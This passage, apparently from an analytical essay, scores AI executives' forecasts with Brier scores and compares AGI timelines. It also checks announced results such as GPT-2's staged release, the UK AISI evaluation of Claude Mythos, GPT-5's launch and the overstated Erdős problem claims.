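A person who fears catastrophe can consistently accept this reply. Suppose the imaginary executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if her company stays among the leaders, and at 12 percent if it quits and a careless rival replaces it. Her fear is then a reason to keep building. But if her company's presence makes everyone else hurry, so that the chance would be only 8 percent without it, she should quit. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Her decision depends on comparing two probabilities that nobody can measure, and her salary gives her a reason to prefer one answer. Coxon and Hubinger both took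 the danger seriously, but one left and the other stayed.

This reply can excuse almost anything. A company can use it to justify releasing a model early because a rival is about to, or raising more money because rivals have more. Every developer can say that someone less careful would take its place, but this can't be true of the least careful one. Acting on the argument also creates more rivals. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, some of its staff then left to found Anthropic, and each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about.

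A promise to stop if everyone else stops has a similar weakness, because a company gives up nothing by making it while nobody expects the condition to be met. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Jack Clark helped write Anthropic's argument for a conditional slowdown three days after the company filed to go public. The critic doesn't consider Clark cynical, and thinks his honest concern keeps "hitting the same competitive wall". The promise would mean more if the company paid to build the tools for checking compliance, opened its own data centres to inspectors first, and named the evidence that would make it stop. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He would be easier to hold to this if he said which test results would change his mind.

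Another test is whether people make sacrifices that wouldn't help a careless rival. Fear of such a rival may justify building AI, but it doesn't justify keeping the fortune it brings. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Keeping that pledge would be good evidence that money wasn't their main motive, but it wouldn't show that they were right about AI or afraid of it.

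A company would reveal the most about its beliefs by giving way to a rival that is ahead and at least as careful. Racing such a rival makes sense for someone who wants to win or get rich, but not for someone who builds AI only to keep it out of careless hands. OpenAI promised to give way in its 2018 Charter, when no rival was close to AGI, but no frontier developer has ever done so.

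## Scoring past forecasts

An executive who gives up money because of a forecast has shown that she believes it. To find out whether her forecasts tend to come true, a listener has to check her earlier ones. Commentators often do this from memory, which gives too much weight to forecasts that turned out to be ridiculous or brilliant.

### From a quotation to a score

A scorer first finds each forecast in its original source, with its date, because people who retell forecasts often drop words such as "may". She then settles the wording and the deadline, and writes a test that someone who disagrees with her about AI would apply in the same way. If she waits until she knows the outcome, she can easily choose a test that gives the answer she wants. After the deadline, she records what happened and calculates a score.

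Choosing a fair test for a forecast is difficult. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. The headcount is a fair test of his advice about training but not of his claim about ability, since hospitals might hire more radiologists even if software read scans better than they did.

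The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's record is her average score over many forecasts. If that average is above 0.25, she would have done better by answering 50 percent every time.

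Squaring the gap gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they actually believe. Suppose the imaginary executive privately thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her systems will do most scientific research within three years. If she says 70 percent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 100 percent to impress investors, it is 0.3 × 1, or 0.30, which is worse. A single result still proves little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should be wrong on one in ten of her 90 percent forecasts.

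Most executives' statements can't be scored like this, because they lack a probability, a deadline or a test. A scorer can decide in advance to read "likely" and "probably" as 70 percent, but the result depends partly on that choice. FutureSearch, which tracks how individual forecasters' AGI dates change, notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do rarely update them.

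### Ninety percent of the code

One of Amodei's forecasts was specific enough to check. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

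He didn't say whose code he meant, but if he meant everybody's, he was badly wrong. Developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30 percent of the code they merged in early 2026, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026). Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports that a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains put the share of new code at 47 percent. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

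Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* uses a more lenient test, counting only code merged at Anthropic. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote about 50 percent of that code, although a few teams had reached 90 percent. Amodei had recently told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams". These statements troubled Redwood more than the failed prediction did, because Anthropic's plan for avoiding catastrophe depends partly on people trusting what it says about its models.

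The share of Anthropic's code written by AI kept rising. Anthropic put it at between 70 and 90 percent in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026), and by June it was more than 80 percent (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's amended share-offering document, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. By the more lenient test, Amodei's forecast came true about a year after its deadline. Redwood had guessed that it would take 9 to 15 months in all, but it took between 15 and 18, so the critics' estimate was also slightly too early.

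Redwood read "three to six months" as roughly a 65 percent chance of success within six months, which gives Amodei a score of 0.42. Reading it as a 90 percent chance would give him 0.81.

By the time the forecast came true, the measure it used had become less informative. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports from the same document that in the third quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If code were a good measure of progress, an engineer would now do in one day what took nine working weeks in 2024. Redwood had warned that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with little value.

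Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits the forecast a year after the blogger put it in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it. The post concedes that AI might well be writing 90 percent of all lines of code and objects only that the remark was too facile, but it gives no measurement either. In January 2026 Amodei made a more demanding forecast, saying the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish.

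### Twelve forecasts

These are some of the industry's best-known forecasts. Several of the quotations come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection that Taylor updates every year.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Can't be scored |
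| Altman, January 2025 | AGI will "probably" arrive during Trump's term | January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of the code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed, but true at Anthropic a year later |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
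| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met, with less than four weeks left |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Right |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians are likely within a year | 2026 | Right, or a few months late |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
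| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 | 2028 | Open |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI in two to three years | 2029 | Open |

Only Legg gave a number. Musk's "for sure" is close to a number. If it means 100 percent and superintelligence doesn't arrive by the end of the year, his forecast will score 1, the worst possible result.

A scorer can be unfair to a speaker by dropping a qualifier. AI Forecast Ledger lists Altman's forecast about agents as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025" and marks it as missed. Altman said they "may" join, so the forecast shouldn't count as a miss, but he deserves no credit for it either.

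In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an AI research intern, and Altman promised a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A goal isn't quite a forecast, and Altman warned then that OpenAI might "totally fail". OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the intern goal. It used "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human research work.

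In the same post, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. That fits a definition that includes human direction, though a manager might expect more independence from a good intern. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. But OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and announced the result, so the success is less certain than an exam result.

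Other forecasts depend even more on what a company chooses to publish. In April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg guessed that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one Meta project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Nobody outside Meta can check his guess without the company's figures.

Public statistics can settle more of Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. He gave it to Axios along with a warning that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) lists the forecast as pending. A scorer who wants a verdict in 2030 should decide now which jobs count as entry-level and whether a job that a company never creates counts as eliminated by AI. Even then, because Amodei said "could," he will be able to deny that he was wrong.

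### The same test for sceptics

People who predicted slower progress than the executives did have mostly escaped this kind of scrutiny, but their record in mathematics is worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts predicted 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, predicted 2035. A Google AI system won gold in July 2025.

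Progress in research mathematics surprised people even more. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems. In November AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026).

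Todd, who has long argued that AGI could come by 2030, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. That forecast scores 0.86, slightly worse than a 90 percent forecast of something that doesn't happen. Schmidt was one of the few who predicted the result, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no probability, but if he meant 2 percent, his forecast scores 0.96.

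Marcus also predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made, and Taylor judges this correct. How accurate Marcus looks therefore depends on which of his forecasts a writer chooses, and the same is true of executives.

Outsiders' forecasts were sometimes accurate. In a survey by the website AI Digest, people forecast how AI would do on several tests by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group, later compared their answers with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best result was 40.7 percent. But some people had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Those who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast that o3 had already beaten by the start of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts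 Fared So Far*. By September 2026 the best FrontierMath score was 94 percent.

Claims that progress had stalled were especially common in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, "What if A.I. doesn't get much better than this?" A question like this can't be scored as right or wrong, just as a forecast that something "may" happen can't. ryan_greenblatt (2025) explained his disappointment more carefully in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought that AI might make a sudden leap that year, and it hadn't. But he also calculated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, so by that measure progress had sped up.

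Some doubts about the technology are still open. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI's success in solving mathematics problems doesn't refute this view. Because the claim has no deadline, only AGI itself could refute it.

### Better at machines than at economies

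Todd scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said "six months", listeners should have expected six to 18. Amodei's forecast about code just fits that range, since it came true within 18 months. Todd has a stake in the result because critics accused him of falling for hype in 2025, but he also lists his own mistakes.

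Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by 2026, and Todd agrees that they were right. Their error about mathematics doesn't seem to extend to the economy. Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in an earlier forecasting tournament, where people underestimated progress on AI tests and, less clearly, overestimated economic indicators.

The AI companies' own revenue is an exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that many readers found absurdly fast, put the leading company's annual revenue rate at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Forecasts that customers would pay for AI have done well, but forecasts that AI would soon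 transform whole economies have failed or haven't reached their target dates.

Researchers can test a new model in a day, but a law firm that buys it has to decide who checks the work and who is to blame for mistakes. One expert on a forecasting panel wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". People also tend to mistake technical forecasts for economic ones. In September 2025 Amodei complained that people thought his prediction about code had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers, though he had never predicted that it would. Readers can therefore give the companies' forecasts about abilities much more credit than their forecasts about jobs.

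### Always two years away?

Critics say that AGI is always two or three years away, however many years pass. Amodei has talked about dates often enough for a reader to test this:

| When he spoke | What he expected | When it would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | 2025 or 2026 |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, perhaps much later |
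| January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| February 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| March 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | 2027 to 2029, with 70 to 80 percent confidence |
| January 2026 | AI better than people at essentially everything | Perhaps 2028 |

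The first statement, which critics often compare with the later ones, describes a much easier achievement, and chatbots arguably managed it on time. The other five describe roughly the same achievement as each other. In the 15 months they cover, the nearest date he mentioned moved from 2026 to about 2028. That date has stayed about two years away, so the charge is partly true of him. But he also gave an outer limit of 2030, which hasn't passed.

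In 2026, when asked about his record, Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That error is as long as the wait he was predicting, though it would be small in a 20-year forecast. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood worried in 2025 that if this forecast failed, Anthropic would admit it late or not at all.

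An honest forecaster can keep pushing back her predicted date. Suppose she thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a one-in-three chance of arriving in any given year. As long as she believes this, she should say each year that AGI will probably arrive within two years, because the chance is 1 − (2/3)², or 56 percent. If her estimate is right, there is a 30 percent chance that three years will pass without AGI, but less than a 2 percent chance that ten will, so each year without AGI should make her a little less confident in the estimate.

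The charge fits Musk better than it fits Amodei. In 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any human in 2025. In 2025, and again in 2026, he expected it that year or the next. He has also described self-driving cars as about a year away almost every year since 2015.

Legg and Hassabis don't fit this pattern. In 2009 Legg published a forecast with an expected date of about 2028, according to Aigazine. In December 2025 he still gave even odds for 2028, so the date had hardly moved in 16 years. Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away. In 2026 he said two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His range was 2028 to 2030 and now ends in 2029. Both men could still be wrong, but the time left until their forecast dates is shrinking.

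### Insiders' dates and outsiders' dates

The best outside comparison is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of its regular panel in April and May 2026. Since everyone defines AGI differently, a date is useful only next to its definition:

| Who | What would have to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI better than people at essentially everything | Perhaps 2028 |
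| Hassabis | Human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg, "minimal AGI" | AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do | Even odds by 2028 |
| Legg, "full AGI" | AI that can also do exceptional things, such as devise new scientific theories | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Outside experts | AI that beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050 |
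| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

Definitions explain part of the gap between Legg and the panel. Matching most people at ordinary tasks is much easier than beating the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and engineers. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg expects full AGI only in the early 2030s. The panel also required a product on sale at a reasonable price, and a single occupation in which AI lagged could delay its date by years. But definitions can't explain the gap between the panel and Amodei, because his standard is at least as demanding and his date is about 20 years earlier.

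The gap is wider still, because the panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought was 80 percent likely. Under that assumption, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80 percent gives roughly 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the even-odds date without the assumption is in the late 2050s. The median expert also gave about a 20 percent chance by 2039, which is enough to justify some preparation.

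The panel's answers may already be out of date. Its members forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the non-profit evaluator METR reported that a model from Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel also answered months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

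A reader who corrected each group's forecasts for its past errors would expect AGI later than Amodei does but before 2050. She couldn't be much more precise, because a group that was too cautious about mathematics might not be too cautious about a milestone that includes every office job.

News reports can make the difference between insiders and outsiders look sharper or newer than it is. In 2025 Gizmodo reported that experts on the same panel gave the tech leaders' rapid timeline only a 23 percent chance. The panel had predicted what share of its members would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. Someone can be certain that 23 percent of a group will choose an answer without giving that answer a 23 percent chance of being true. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out this distinction.

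According to Voss's October 2026 headline, Kokotajlo had pushed his AGI forecast back to 2034, but he had made that change by January. He and his co-author Eli Lifland had since moved their dates closer because of rapid progress at Anthropic, according to FutureSearch. A reader who saw only the headline would have wrongly concluded that one of the best-known forecasters was moving his forecast later.

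### Choosing which forecasts to score

AI Forecast Ledger found that one of its five settled forecasts had come true. Taylor concluded that most forecasts about 2025 had overestimated AI, while Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. All three can be right, even though they covered overlapping periods, because they scored different forecasts. The ledger records "the loudest" predictions, which are usually extreme. Taylor collected whatever forecasts she came across, and she notes that people who make striking forecasts about the next year tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd relied mostly on surveys, which also include answers from cautious people.

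Anyone who wants to prove a point can do the same thing on purpose. Suppose the imaginary executive has made 20 forecasts and half came true. Her publicist could list only the ten successes and a critic only the ten failures, and both lists would be accurate.

Marking forecasts only as hits or misses can mislead too. The ledger's one hit is a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, that AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He had bet on this against the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. But when they recorded their views in 2022, Yudkowsky gave it a probability of at least 16 percent and Christiano 8 percent. At those figures, Yudkowsky scores 0.71 and Christiano 0.85, where lower is better. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25, better than either.

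A scorer can prevent cherry-picking by fixing a sampling rule before she looks at the outcomes. For example, she could take every statement with a date in it that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made during 2025 in official posts and in interviews with a published transcript. This rule would include dull forecasts along with famous ones. Nobody appears to have published a record like this for the companies' leaders.

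The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a list of predictions every autumn in his annual *State of AI Report* and grades the whole list a year later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that two of the ten predictions from 2025 were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, Benaich requires all of them to be met, not just the easiest. But the last of his nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", and he doesn't define AGI, so he will have to decide what he meant after he knows what happened.

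A scorer should also count the statements that were too vague to score. Otherwise an executive could make two accurate forecasts and forty that nobody can check, and end up with a perfect record.

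## Checking announced results against outside evidence

A forecast may take years to check, but an announced result has already happened, so outsiders can sometimes check it within days. Suppose the imaginary executive says that her system has "discovered a new antibiotic". It may have designed a molecule that nobody had made before, or picked one from a list that chemists gave it. Her staff may have thrown out its worst suggestions by hand. The antibiotic may be the one success among 10,000 candidates, and no other laboratory may have tried it on bacteria. Her sentence fits all of these, and five questions help a listener find out which one happened:

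| Question | What a good answer includes |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the system do? | The task it had, and what people already knew |
| How much did people help? | Who chose the problem, guided the attempts and corrected mistakes |
| How many attempts failed? | The total number of attempts as well as the successes |
| Who outside the company could check it? | People with no stake in the result who had the proof, the data or the model |
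| What did they find? | Their conclusions, including what they couldn't test |

Without an outside check, readers have only the company's word for what the task was, how much help the model had and how often it failed. These checks are hardest to get when a company says its model is too dangerous to release, because most people who doubt the claim can't try the model.

### GPT-2, withheld in 2019

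OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It could often write several coherent paragraphs, which was remarkable at the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version and called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

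Many AI researchers laughed, and some joked about OpenAI's name. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, pointed out on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Others complained that they couldn't reproduce OpenAI's work. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* sided with OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make, that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth, and that AI research could continue safely only if researchers considered misuse.

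In May OpenAI changed its plan to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8 percent the size of the full model and the next was about a quarter. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model. OpenAI released it that November.

The evidence collected in the meantime supported OpenAI's claims about GPT-2's abilities, but not its concerns about misuse. *How to Share Dangerous AI* summarises the company's report from that August. OpenAI's partners confirmed that readers could find GPT-2's writing as credible as New York Times articles, and that the text was very difficult to detect. But OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions it had released, and knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Withholding it could therefore have delayed misuse by only a few months.

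OpenAI had no reason to invent its finding about the misuse of GPT-2, because the finding made the company's caution look unnecessary. But the finding is weaker than it sounds, since people who can't tell GPT-2's text from a journalist's would also struggle to notice misuse.

OpenAI's original claim was also milder than people remember. The company expressed concern and described an experiment, while journalists wrote headlines calling the model too dangerous to release. Although Altman now calls the worry misplaced, the company had been honest about an ability that outsiders later confirmed, and the public lost very little from its precaution.

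### Claude Mythos Preview, restricted in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as exceptionally good at computer security tasks. At first it gave the model only to a limited group of industry partners, so that they could prepare for how others might misuse such a model.

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos, speaking on the Core Memory podcast, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the announcement "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people you were about to drop a bomb on them, then offering to sell them a "bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as an excuse to keep AI in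 the hands of a few.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, who unlike Altman doesn't sell a competing product, was sceptical too. In a video interview posted as Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), he said that many smaller models were just as capable and that, on the evidence "right now", Mythos might not be the big advance people thought it was.

Unlike in 2019, a government body could test the model. Within about a week, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It found that Mythos was "a step up over previous frontier models", in a field where models were already improving fast. Mythos performed similarly to other recent leading models on separate security exercises, but stood out when it had to link many steps into one long attack. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise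 weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results partly reconcile Schneier's view with Anthropic's. Someone comparing models on individual exercises would have seen little new, but a long task would have shown a real advance. However, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, concluded that it was still unclear how great a threat Mythos posed.

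AISI tested a newer version in May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, the rise could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI had also underestimated how fast the whole field was improving. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's abilities in this area were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

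Anthropic's claim about the model's ability has therefore held up well. OpenAI soon had a model that also beat AISI's forecast, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger to sell Mythos. The existence of OpenAI's model also limits what Anthropic could achieve by restricting its own. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI systems can do damage outside a simulation too.

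Whether Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos is a separate question from how capable it was, and depends on how many attacks a wider release would have caused and how many flaws the partners fixed first. Maintainers of widely used software are well placed to judge how many flaws were fixed, because they have to confirm that a reported flaw is real before they can fix it. Their count of serious, confirmed flaws would be better evidence than a developer's count of flaws its model had reported. The announcement may also have been good marketing, as Altman said, without being false.

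### GPT-5 and the Death Star

Altman raised expectations for GPT-5 too high. The day before OpenAI launched it on 7 August 2025, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. At the launch he said that GPT-3 was like a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like a PhD-level expert in any subject.

GPT-5's launch went badly. OpenAI's presentation included a bar chart in which a lower score had a taller bar. The model was supposed to switch automatically to longer reasoning when a question needed it, but the switching system broke on the first day, and Altman admitted that this made the model seem "way dumber". People posted its spelling mistakes and mislabelled maps. Many also missed the friendlier GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT but quickly brought back for paying customers.

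"PhD-level expert" doesn't specify what the system did. Doctoral students spend years on one problem, and few of them are experts in anything else. METR made a more useful comparison when it estimated that GPT-5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for o3, OpenAI's previous best model. GPT-5 was therefore a clear improvement after less than four months, roughly in line with earlier progress.

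Many users compared GPT-5 with Altman's description of it and decided that AI had stalled. But disappointment depends on what people were promised as well as on what they got. If Altman had promised a model that could handle somewhat longer tasks than o3, fewer people would have watched the launch, but more would have been pleased with the same model.

### Ten solved problems that were already solved

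In October 2025 OpenAI's staff exaggerated what GPT-5 had done in mathematics. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website that marks each as open or solved. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, repeated the news but said that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to Fortune (2025).

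Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Sellke's phrase was accurate, but Weil's, which differed by a couple of words, was false. The word "found" also helped mislead people, because it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up.

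Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post. Another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had made a similar announcement that 100,000 people saw. Marcus connected it with an earlier paper, with Bubeck as first author, which suggested that GPT-4 might reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Hassabis and Marcus both had reasons to enjoy the mistake, but any mathematician could check Bloom's correction by reading the old papers.

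GPT-5's work was still useful, because finding a forgotten proof that the keeper of the list had missed can save a mathematician months of work. If Weil had called it a very good literature search, he would have been right, though he probably would have got less attention.

The mistake was mainly evidence about how carefully OpenAI's staff checked their posts. It showed that GPT-5 hadn't solved those ten problems, but very little about what the next models would be able to do. Some readers still drew a larger conclusion, including Olson (2025), whose *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* treated the mistake as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier".

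Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample that settled a question Erdős had asked in 1946. Bloom, who had corrected Weil, was among the mathematicians who put their names to a paper verifying it. Mentat's *The redemption proof* tells the two stories together, so people clearly remembered Weil's error. This doesn't show that they believed the new result any less, and they had little reason to, since Bloom's name was on the paper.

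A false announcement should make a listener more suspicious of the company's next one, but only until someone else checks the new result. Suppose a listener has seen ten mathematical announcements from OpenAI, and nine held up. After another failure, her confidence in the next announcement should fall from 90 percent to 9 in 11, or about 82 percent. Suppose also that independent mathematicians endorse 99 percent of correct proofs and 1 percent of wrong ones. Their endorsement of the next proof multiplies the odds that it is correct by 99, which raises her confidence from 82 percent to about 99.8 percent. Without the second failure, it would have reached about 99.9 percent, so that failure makes almost no difference once others have verified the result.

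### How much people helped

Outsiders can check a finished proof more easily than they can judge how much people helped with it. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set ten research problems, called First Proof, whose answers they had not published. Their rules barred people from giving an AI system any mathematical help. OpenAI tried the problems with a model it was still training. The model first solved two of them and later, by the company's estimate, at least three more. OpenAI said that the model worked with "limited human supervision", that people sometimes suggested strategies when they asked it to try again, and that outside experts gave feedback.

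OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that staff made suggestions to the model. But listeners can't tell from the finished proofs whether a suggestion saved the model a few minutes or gave it the approach it needed. A complete log of the messages between staff and the model would show which.

People outside a company can also contribute without meaning to. OpenAI's Millennium Prize result, announced on 8 September 2026, raised the question of whether this had happened. An internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed the news, and that researchers wondered whether they could safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. One of those mathematicians,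 Tristan Buckmaster, gave an account of how OpenAI's work had begun, which the company denied.

OpenAI had also described its result on a call with reporters before publishing the proof, according to The Next Web. The company said about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours, but Buckmaster hadn't seen the agents' output. He and Levent Alpöge had published papers on related problems in a form that anyone could check by computer. On the day of the announcement, outsiders could therefore verify these smaller results but not OpenAI's.

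### 722 manuscripts

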